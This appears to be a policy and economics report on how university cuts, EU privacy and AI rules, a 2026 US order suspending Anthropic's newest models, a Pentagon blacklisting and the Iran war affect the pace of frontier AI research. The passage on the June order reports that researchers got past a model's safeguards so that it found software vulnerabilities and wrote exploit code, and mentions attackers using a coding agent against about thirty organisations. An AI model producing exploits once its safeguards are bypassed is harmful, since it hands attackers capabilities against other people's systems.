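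In the short run, cuts to universities can hardly slow the development of frontier models, because the labs don't need NSF's money or permission for their next training run. In 2024 OpenAI alone spent about five times as much on research compute as NSF planned to spend on all AI research in 2025. NSF says it supports only about 4% of the country's graduate students in science and engineering, although its share of doctoral students is probably higher because most master's students pay for themselves.

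Universities supply AI labs with methods and people, and a method can take a couple of years or several decades to become important. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s, but labs only recently made it central to training models that reason. In 2022, Stanford researchers introduced FlashAttention, a way to speed up a basic calculation in language models, and it spread through the industry within a year or two. A cut to university research in 2026 could therefore leave the labs without a useful technique in 2028, though companies might well discover it themselves.

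Losing future researchers takes longer to affect the pace of research. A student turned away from a doctoral program in autumn 2026 would have finished in about 2031 or 2032. If smaller cohorts eventually left the labs with 10% fewer researchers than they would otherwise have had, methods would improve about 6% more slowly, according to Tadepalli's formula from the dispute over Anthropic's speed-up. At the growth rates in the earlier two-lab example, the overall pace would fall by less than 2%.

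That is a small loss, but the formula treats all researchers as interchangeable, and Waldinger's findings on star scientists suggest they aren't. If the few people who would have had the best ideas are among those who leave, the loss could be several times larger. It would also be impossible to measure, because nobody would know which ideas were missing.

The long-term damage that matters so much in the history of German science may matter less for AI, because AI is doing more of the research itself, than for fields where people will still do most of the research in twenty years. The METR research note from February 2026 forecasts that AI will do 99% of AI research by about 2032. If that is right, the missing graduates would have reached the labs just as the labs stopped needing them. If automation takes until the 2040s, the shortage will have time to affect the labs.

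Some of the policies may even speed up frontier research for a while, because AI researchers who give up on academic careers often join industry labs, which have far more compute. Their departure leaves universities with fewer teachers, a loss Roger Schank was already worried about in 1984.

### Slower research or research elsewhere

A scientist's departure can hurt a department without slowing research worldwide. Many of the scientists whom Germany dismissed continued their work in Britain and the United States, and Waldinger's comparison of German departments doesn't measure what they achieved there. Whether an American departure slows research depends on what work the scientist can do afterwards. One scientist in the Associated Press story moved to Helsinki with five years of guaranteed funding worth about $3 million, and may well get more done there than while waiting for an American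 grant.

Jia and colleagues found that fields that suffered more from the investigations grew more slowly in both the United States and China, a sign of a real slowdown. According to Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, the two countries produced fewer publications in those fields than the rest of the world, so the research did not simply move from America to China. But because the comparison is with the rest of the world, some of the work could have moved to other countries.

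The First World War is a more extreme example. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, compares scientists who had relied on the latest foreign research with those who had relied on research from their own country. When the war and a later boycott cut off international contact, both the output of basic science and its use in new technology fell.

Both cases concern broken contacts between scientists, which do more damage than migration. An AI researcher who moves from California to London can still read new papers the day they appear and work with former colleagues online, but may lose access to compute, since most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. When someone leaves research altogether, or a student never starts, the field loses all the work they would have done.

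The American cuts probably move more AI research than they stop, sending some abroad and some from universities to companies. Any slowdown in worldwide AI research should be slight before 2030. The loss of American advantage could be larger than that slowdown, especially if China attracts the researchers who leave. The most useful early sign would be the number of students starting doctorates in machine learning each autumn in the United States, Europe and China. A fall only in the United States would mean that research was moving, while a fall in all three would mean that fewer people were entering the field.

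## European privacy and AI rules

AI research depends on personal data and on permission to sell the result, and the European Union (EU) regulates both. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed personal data since May 2018, and the AI Act of 2024 governs AI systems and models. Critics blame both laws for Europe's weak position in AI. Economists have had time to measure some of the GDPR's effects, but the AI Act's heaviest rules do not apply yet.

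### What the two laws require

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. Text collected from the web contains a great deal of it. People can ask a company to show, correct or erase the data it holds about them, but removing a record's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the record from a database. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023 partly on GDPR grounds.

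The law applies to every company established in the EU and to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there. A French lab that trains a model on Americans' data therefore has to comply, while an American lab training on the same data at home does not.

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few, such as social scoring. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan among the high-risk uses, for which developers have to do the most work. Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, must document each model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic" risks, which its provider must assess and reduce. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out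 how. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to consider whether the model could automate AI research. Neither the Act nor the EU's privacy law caps how capable a model may become, as some proposals would.

The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on sale or into use. A university can therefore train and study a model without following the Act, but the exemption is less useful to a commercial lab. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that the duties on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including its development before release. A lab that plans to sell a very large model in Europe has to start assessing it early.

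The EU's AI Act is less clear about models that a lab keeps to itself and uses for research. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the Act covers such internal use unless the model serves only scientific research. However, the Act refers to a provider's "own use in the Union", so whether it applies may depend on where the lab runs the model. Pistillo also considers other grounds for applying the Act, such as people in the EU using the system's output.

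### The postponement of 2026

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. Developers needed technical standards to know how to comply, but Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the bodies published the first standard only in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In it, lawmakers acknowledge that delays in standards and national preparations had made the burden "heavier than expected". The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

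| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | Not in the original Act | December 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
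| High-risk systems built into products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Frontier labs gained little from the delay, because it didn't change the starting date for general-purpose models. The European Union did make some development work easier, by letting more companies test high-risk products in real conditions before selling them and letting more use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that the EU has only gained time. A separate proposal to amend the data protection rules was still before the Parliament in May, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

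### Start-ups after the GDPR

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the American change from the European one. This removes the effect of any permanent European disadvantage and isolates the effect of the GDPR, provided that investment in Europe and America would otherwise have moved in parallel.

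With data from July 2017 to September 2018, they found 17.6% fewer deals a week in Europe and a 39.6% fall in average deal size. Their published 2021 version covers January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, monthly deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% for start-ups that relied more on data and 34% for early-stage deals, and young AI companies usually belong to both groups.

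Some of that investment may have moved rather than disappeared. If Europe and the United States each had 100 deals and investors moved ten from Europe to the United States, Europe would have 90 and the United States 110. Europe would then be 18% below its benchmark, the United States, although it had lost only 10% of its deals and the total hadn't changed. The team found similar results when it compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the United States, so such a shift is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

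American investors seem to have pulled back from Europe. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compares data-heavy industries with other industries in both Europe and the United States, which removes the effect of any shock that hit all European start-ups equally. In Europe's data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. American investors also led fewer rounds and invested alone less often. A start-up without an American lead investor may lose more than money, because lead investors also help to evaluate young companies and organise their funding.

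### Apps and cloud computing

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as sharply. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the missing ones included many that people would have used. The same could be true of AI start-ups, whose success is also hard to predict.

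The study mainly compares apps before and after the GDPR, because the law protects European users wherever an app's developer is based and the team could find hardly any unaffected apps. Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) suggest that apps may instead have disappeared because Google began its first big removal of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. The number of apps in Google's store started to fall in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied, and dropped by more than 116,000 in a single day. Apple's store, where apps also had to comply with the GDPR, had no comparable drop.

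The Oxford critique seems convincing on the apps that disappeared, but less so on the missing new ones. Janßen and colleagues found that new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's clean-up can't explain, although a maturing app market might explain part of it. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. So the GDPR clearly stopped some apps, but probably far fewer than a third.

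*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has the best evidence on computing. It uses records from a large cloud provider from 2015 to 2021 to compare European companies with similar American ones in the same industry. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the comparison implied they would have without it. Data and computing are strong complements, so when data became more expensive, companies could not easily replace it with computing and used less of both.

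The study estimated that the GDPR had made data 22% more expensive to use. This raised total production costs by only 0.6% in software and 0.1% in manufacturing, because data is a small part of most companies' costs. The study covers ordinary business computing before 2022, which had little in common with training a frontier model, and it leaves out multinational companies and any effect on innovation. Costs rose less for larger and more compute-intensive companies, which suggests that frontier labs can easily bear the routine costs. A regulator's order to stop using certain data would be a much bigger problem for them.

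### The AI Act and Europe's older problems

Economists can't yet study the high-risk rules of the AI Act in this way, but they do have cost estimates. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The median European deal in the 2018 study by Jia, Jin and Wagman was $1.42 million, so the upper estimate for one product would take about 3% of such a funding round. This is a nuisance for a small company, but hardly enough to explain why Europe is behind the leaders in AI. Complaints in official consultations are weaker evidence, since companies that want lighter rules have a reason to overstate the burden.

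The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025, and several well-known product delays before then had other legal causes. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, about two months after most of the world, because of questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In 2024, Apple held back its AI features in the EU and cited a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. That year, after a dispute over personal data, Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 barred companies based in the EU from using the versions that could interpret images. Meta's decision matters most for research because European companies lost the right to build on those models, while Bard's delay mainly affected customers.

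Europe was also behind before either law applied. The sample that Jia, Jin and Wagman used in 2018 came mostly from before the GDPR took effect, and its median American deal was $3 million, more than twice the European median. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia were already large American companies. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital and the United States 52%, and that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A European start-up also has to sell across many languages and national legal systems. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, cited Draghi's report as part of the background to the 2026 amendment.

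These older causes make it very hard to measure the AI Act's effect by comparing investment in Europe and the United States. A difference-in-differences estimate removes the effect of a European disadvantage only if that effect stays constant. Since 2022, Europe has had an energy crisis and American labs have raised tens of billions of dollars, and a simple comparison would attribute the effects of both to the Act.

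### Uncertainty and relocation

Uncertainty may have done more damage than compliance costs. The GDPR requires companies to work out which protective measures are appropriate, and national authorities may enforce it differently. INFORMS reports that investment fell most in the first six months and that only some of the effects continued over the next six. This is consistent with some investors waiting to see how regulators would behave. Investors who wait and then invest cause a one-time delay (a level effect), while those who leave for good reduce the number of new companies every year. The data end in April 2019, which is too early to distinguish delayed investment from permanent withdrawal.

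By this reasoning, postponing the AI Act has mixed effects. Developers can put off the cost of compliance, but they also wait longer to learn what compliance involves, and they have already seen the deadline move once. Someone designing a medical product in late 2026 still doesn't have most of the standards the product will have to meet in 2028.

Moving to California frees a company from only some European rules. A company that sells to Europeans must follow the GDPR and the AI Act wherever it is based, and one that does its research in Europe can use the AI Act's research exemption until its model goes into use. But a company based in Europe must follow the GDPR even for data about people elsewhere, and its internal models may fall under the AI Act. Both are reasons to train models and run AI researchers outside Europe. The studies of start-ups give clearer evidence that money has moved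 than that laboratories or people have.

### The case that rules help

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Michael Porter and others made a similar argument earlier in environmental economics, where they said that good rules push companies towards better technology. Common standards could also save a developer from satisfying 27 different national authorities.

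Evidence from the GDPR contradicts the claim about investment, at least in the first year. Abiri's argument about clarity is more plausible, but it depends on rules that companies can understand, and most of the AI Act's standards have not yet been published. A fairer test would come a few years after they are. Trust is also hard to measure. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, though this partly continued an earlier trend. None of the main studies measured whether people became more willing to use new products as a result.

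Early rules might also prevent scandals that lead to harsher ones. The ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent supports the idea that scandals lead to harsher rules, since lawmakers added it in response to the spread of "nudification" apps, in an amendment that otherwise mostly relaxed the AI Act. But the Act was already in force when these apps spread, so it did not prevent this scandal. The ban is also fairly narrow. It restricts sale and use, but the amendment still lets developers build the technical ability to generate images.

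### Effects on the frontier

European rules can slow the frontier labs, nearly all of which are outside the EU, by reducing their revenue. Suppose that a lab earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe and releases one big model a year there, three months late. If Europeans bought nothing from it during those three months, it would lose 5% of its annual revenue. If it then bought 5% less compute, at a time when training compute grows fivefold a year, it would be about 12 days behind schedule. Leaving Europe completely would put it about seven weeks behind. In both cases the lab would stay that far behind schedule, rather than fall further behind each year. The 12-day estimate is probably too high, because customers would keep paying for the older model.

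The revenue effect is therefore small at the frontier, but the loss to Europe is larger because start-ups that never receive funding can't train researchers or attract other companies. Some of their work will happen in the United States instead. Nobody knows how much, because the GDPR studies don't track the founders of these start-ups.

Labs can avoid a regional rule only as long as other regions don't copy it. By early 2022, 157 countries had data privacy laws, and many of them had followed the European example. The same could happen with rules on models that labs use internally. California already requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from such models, so an American lab that keeps its AI researchers out of Europe may still have to satisfy a regulator at home.

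## Government orders that cut off AI models

Labs usually have months or years to prepare for a new law, but an order to withdraw a finished model can take effect the same day. Researchers who use the model also lose a tool. Italy's data protection authority issued such an order in 2023. In June 2026 the American government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company ended up switching them off for every customer.

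### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the chatbot. The service returned in late April after OpenAI responded to the complaints. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare them with programmers in Italy.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied how Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected programmers' output. They compared professional programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Their preferred measure of output was the release, a finished version of a program that others can download. On an average day, about 2.4% of the programmers who listed an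 employer or other organisation published a release. The ban roughly halved that share in Italy over the first two working days. Over the next three, they found no significant difference.

Italians also quickly found workarounds. Searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose relative to the rest of the EU, and so did use of Tor, which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the programmers had probably lost output because they spent time getting around the ban.

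The estimate that releases halved is fragile. Releases are rare, and given the standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no clear change on any measure.

A year later, the two economists replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and looked at the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, with small losses on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output on the first two working days after the ban, and the quality of their output rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's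 wrong answers had been slowing the less experienced programmers down. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

Four days are too few to show how people would have adapted to a long ban, and GitHub's own AI assistant, Copilot, kept working. The bigger problem is that losing a tool that answered short questions, often wrongly, is hardly comparable to losing one that can do a day's programming. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, while the best models of early 2026 reached about 12 hours.

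### The order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners who used it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either one. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a foreign person is anyone, anywhere, who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident.

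In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and covered the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
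|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General release | Trusted partners only |
| June 12 | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| June 26 | Still off | Allowed for certain partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| July 1 | Back worldwide | Back for a set of American organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Customers lost Fable for nearly three weeks, and it came back with tighter safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and, in over 99% of cases, blocks the bypass that had worried officials. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to the older Opus 4.8.

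The company also promised officials earlier access to future models, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and significant compute for government research. Some of this continued existing cooperation, so it is unclear how much the government had demanded. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

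### Why a more capable model drew an order

Officials had reasons to worry about AI hacking before June. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, discovered in September 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The paper also cites British tests that used a simulated attack on a company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. The paper also reports Anthropic's claim that an early version of its strongest model had found serious security flaws in all the main operating systems and web browsers without human help.

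The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read the Amazon report, said on X that it showed "capabilities defenders need", according to Fortune.

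These tests make the reported bypass look minor, but they don't fully address the government's concern. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, a better bypass might have given any user the hacking skills that Anthropic reserved for its partners. Commerce left the weaker models alone even though they could do everything in the report. It seems to have acted because of how much Fable could do without its safeguards, rather than what the Amazon researchers had made it do.

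Hostility towards Anthropic may also have played a part, since the company was already in a public fight with the administration, but it can't be the whole explanation. On June 26 another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of trusted partners first, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government was therefore concerned about capable models from at least one competitor too, though it made a request of that company rather than issuing an order as it did to Anthropic.

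Lawyers doubt that Commerce had the authority to issue the order. In official opinions since 2009, the department had held that remote use of software is not an export, because the user never receives the program. Harvard Law Review expects the government to argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to an export, but finds little support for this in the existing rules. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented and says the order departed sharply from the administration's hands-off policy on AI.

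The legal doubts matter because labs can't easily predict what will trigger the next order. Anthropic objected that no developer can prevent every bypass, so the same standard would essentially stop all new releases by frontier labs. Anthropic has a stake in this argument, but the technical premise is probably right.

### What the June order could cost research

The available figures show no collapse in Anthropic's sales, although lost revenue was the most obvious threat. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, when almost all of the outage occurred. Revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter. The company lost money that quarter mainly because of its spending on short-term compute. Sales might still have been higher without the order, since some customers may have hesitated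 to rely on Fable again.

A rough calculation suggests that the direct loss was small. Suppose the two models would have brought in a fifth of Anthropic's sales during the 19-day outage, which is a generous estimate for models three days old, and that nobody used an older Claude model instead. The outage would then have cost about 1% of annual revenue. If the company bought 1% less compute as a result, the method used above for lost European sales gives a delay of about two days.

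An order can also disrupt a lab's access to investors' money. During the suspension, FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would complete its share sale by May 21, 2027, from about 88% to 78%. It expected the delay to come from regulators examining the new risk in the prospectus rather than from weaker demand for the shares. But the government lifted the order soon afterwards, and Anthropic published its prospectus in October, so the forecast is more useful for judging how a long order could affect a share sale than for measuring this order's effect.

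Anthropic's foreign employees were barred from Mythos for two weeks and apparently from Fable for a few days longer. The amount of research they lost is not documented. If 30% of the company's researchers had to use an older model and each got 20% less done, research labour would fall by 6% and, by Tadepalli's formula, methods would improve about 3% more slowly. Over two weeks, the company would lose roughly half a day's progress.

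A longer order that covered every model would be far more serious, because AI now does much of the work at frontier labs. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If its staff are right that AI multiplies their research labour about twelvefold, losing that help would cut the rate at which methods improve to about a quarter of its current level, assuming the lab keeps all its compute for experiments. That is a much larger loss than half a day in two weeks, so an order's effect depends heavily on whether researchers can fall back on a slightly older model.

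Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Researchers outside Anthropic presumably lost work in the same way, though nobody seems to have measured how much. The classifier is a smaller but longer-lasting problem. Until Anthropic improves it, the classifier will send some legitimate coding requests to a weaker model.

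The order also took up technical staff's time. Anthropic sent senior engineers and researchers to Washington to argue against it, had others retrain the safeguards, and then promised teams and compute for joint work with the government. If that work takes a constant share of the lab's resources, it lowers the level of the lab's research output but not its long-run growth rate. Some of the effort is still useful, because better safeguards may prevent another suspension.

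Foreign governments may react more slowly but with larger effects. French president Emmanuel Macron warned that Europeans could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where the United States could deny others its GPS signal and even its European allies spent heavily on their own system. If governments do the same with AI, American labs could lose customers while research elsewhere gains money. Open-weight models would benefit too, since a developer can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded.

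### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over how the military could use Anthropic's models. The company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 and wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

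When the talks failed in February 2026, President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the Pentagon and told federal agencies to stop using its products. PBS reported that the Pentagon got six months to replace Claude in systems that already used it. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts contractors from using its models in military work.

In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence how its models behave was itself a security risk. The company replied that the designation was arbitrary and unconstitutional. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco largely agreed with Anthropic and found one designation to be unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. But the Pentagon had issued a second designation under a different law, and an appeals court in Washington upheld it on September 25 (*US appeals court upholds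 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026).

Two of the three judges found sufficient grounds for the Pentagon's concern. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon had given it no proper notice or chance to respond.

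The direct financial loss is modest, since the whole $200 million contract equals a little over 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the designation covers only Claude's direct use in the department's contracts, so most customers could continue using Claude as before. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models.

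A larger loss would have to come from commercial customers who want to avoid trouble with the government. Anthropic warned investors that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the federal ban and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan adds that customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies have to disclose such risks before they sell shares, so these warnings are not evidence that many customers have left.

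The federal ban also took tools away from government scientists. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and was in use at Lawrence Berkeley when the ban came. NASA and the Treasury were among the agencies that told FedScoop they had stopped using Anthropic's technology or planned to. Some agencies replaced it with other companies' models, so they probably lost only the time their staff spent switching and testing. Switching is possible only while competitors offer similar models, and agencies could not do it if the government restricted all of them at once.

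## The 2026 war with Iran and the supply of computing power

The war with Iran has interrupted shipments of gas and helium to the Asian factories that make AI chips, exposed data centres in the Gulf to missiles, and reduced the oil income that Gulf states invest in American AI companies. It has hardly affected existing models, whereas the orders against Anthropic cut people off from finished models without affecting the supply of chips.

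### From air strikes to stalemate

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and most ships stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG) passed through the strait. Qatar's Ras Laffan complex, which exports LNG and helium, stopped work on March 2 after attacks. That month, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

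A ceasefire in April did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's lead negotiator ruled out reopening it while the American naval blockade continued, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*. By December the war was in its tenth month and had become what the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf’s Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe* calls a prolonged, low-grade conflict. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) puts visible traffic at 6% of its prewar level, or about eight ships a day instead of 138. The true number is higher, because Gulf producers were still exporting oil on tankers that had switched off their transponders, as Tan (2026) noted in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*.

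### Helium and other materials

Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers during etching, to carry other gases and to find leaks. Nothing else does these jobs on an industrial scale, and Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium before the war. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI economy runs on helium* that the rating agency Moody's had warned in April that the loss of Qatari helium threatened the supply of AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were planning to spend about $650 billion on American AI infrastructure in 2026.

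The world used about 170 million cubic metres of helium in 2025 and produced about 184 million. Without Qatar, production would be about 129 million, or 24% less than demand. Chipmakers also use about 24% of the world's helium, according to a figure cited in Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). The remaining supply would cover their needs three times over, provided they could outbid hospitals, laboratories and makers of optical fibre. They probably can, because helium is a small cost for a factory that makes AI chips. The gas company Linde also opened a storage cavern in Texas in 2025 that can hold more than 85 million cubic metres, enough to cover the whole shortfall for two years if the cavern was full when the war began.

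Getting helium to the factories that need it is harder than finding enough of it. Liquid helium can be stored in its containers for only about 45 days, so chipmakers need regular deliveries. Taiwan was especially exposed. It bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix had enough helium to last until at least June and were paying extra for American supplies.

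By mid-July, the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10. Hsiao (2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*) interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the Middle East's supply problems to ease soon. In October, the American government classed helium as a critical material (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). About 30% of the world's supply was still missing in November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

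Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, points out that the new arrangement has its own weakness. An American export limit or a long breakdown at an American plant would now affect all three countries at once.

Besides helium, the war threatens supplies of bromine and sulfur, the entrepreneur Tony Pan writes in an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum. South Korea buys more than 90% of its bromine from Israel (Pan, in *What war in the Middle East means for AI*). About half of the world's seaborne sulfur trade used to pass through Hormuz, and copper producers need large amounts of sulfur. A shortage would affect AI slowly, by raising the price of cables and transformers for data centres that companies have yet to build.

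### Gas and electricity in Taiwan and South Korea

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix, in South Korea, control almost 80% of the market for high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan and South Korea import their gas by ship and use it to generate much of their electricity. Epoch AI puts the share at 30% to 40%, while Pan says that gas generates about half of Taiwan's electricity and that Taiwan stores less than two weeks' supply. By April, gas prices in Asia and Europe had risen by about 70%.

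Even a very large increase in electricity prices would not make AI chips unprofitable to produce. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. Epoch AI estimates that this cost around $3 billion, less than 3% of the company's revenue. TSMC keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit, so the price of electricity would have to rise nearly eighteenfold to eliminate that profit. Epoch AI cites an Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimate that a one-year closure of the strait could push European gas to almost four times its pre-war price. If TSMC's electricity price also quadrupled, the bill would come to about 12% of its 2024 revenue. That would cut significantly into profit, but TSMC could afford it and could pass much of the cost on to Nvidia.

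Running out of gas would be far worse, since factories can't buy electricity that power stations can't generate. Taiwan's government said in the spring that a major LNG producer, which it did not name, had promised to meet its needs. Epoch AI also expects both governments to ration other businesses before chip factories. Taiwan had less than two weeks of gas in storage, so it could not have kept its gas-fired power stations running through nine months of closure without finding cargoes elsewhere. It seems to have found them, though presumably at a high price.

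Higher energy prices are a bigger problem for planned data centres than for existing ones. An Nvidia H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and can earn more than $15,000 in rent, so owners would keep running the ones they have even if electricity doubled in price. But Epoch AI thinks a 10% to 20% increase in total costs could stop some planned projects in Europe and Asia. The chips for those projects could go to the United States instead.

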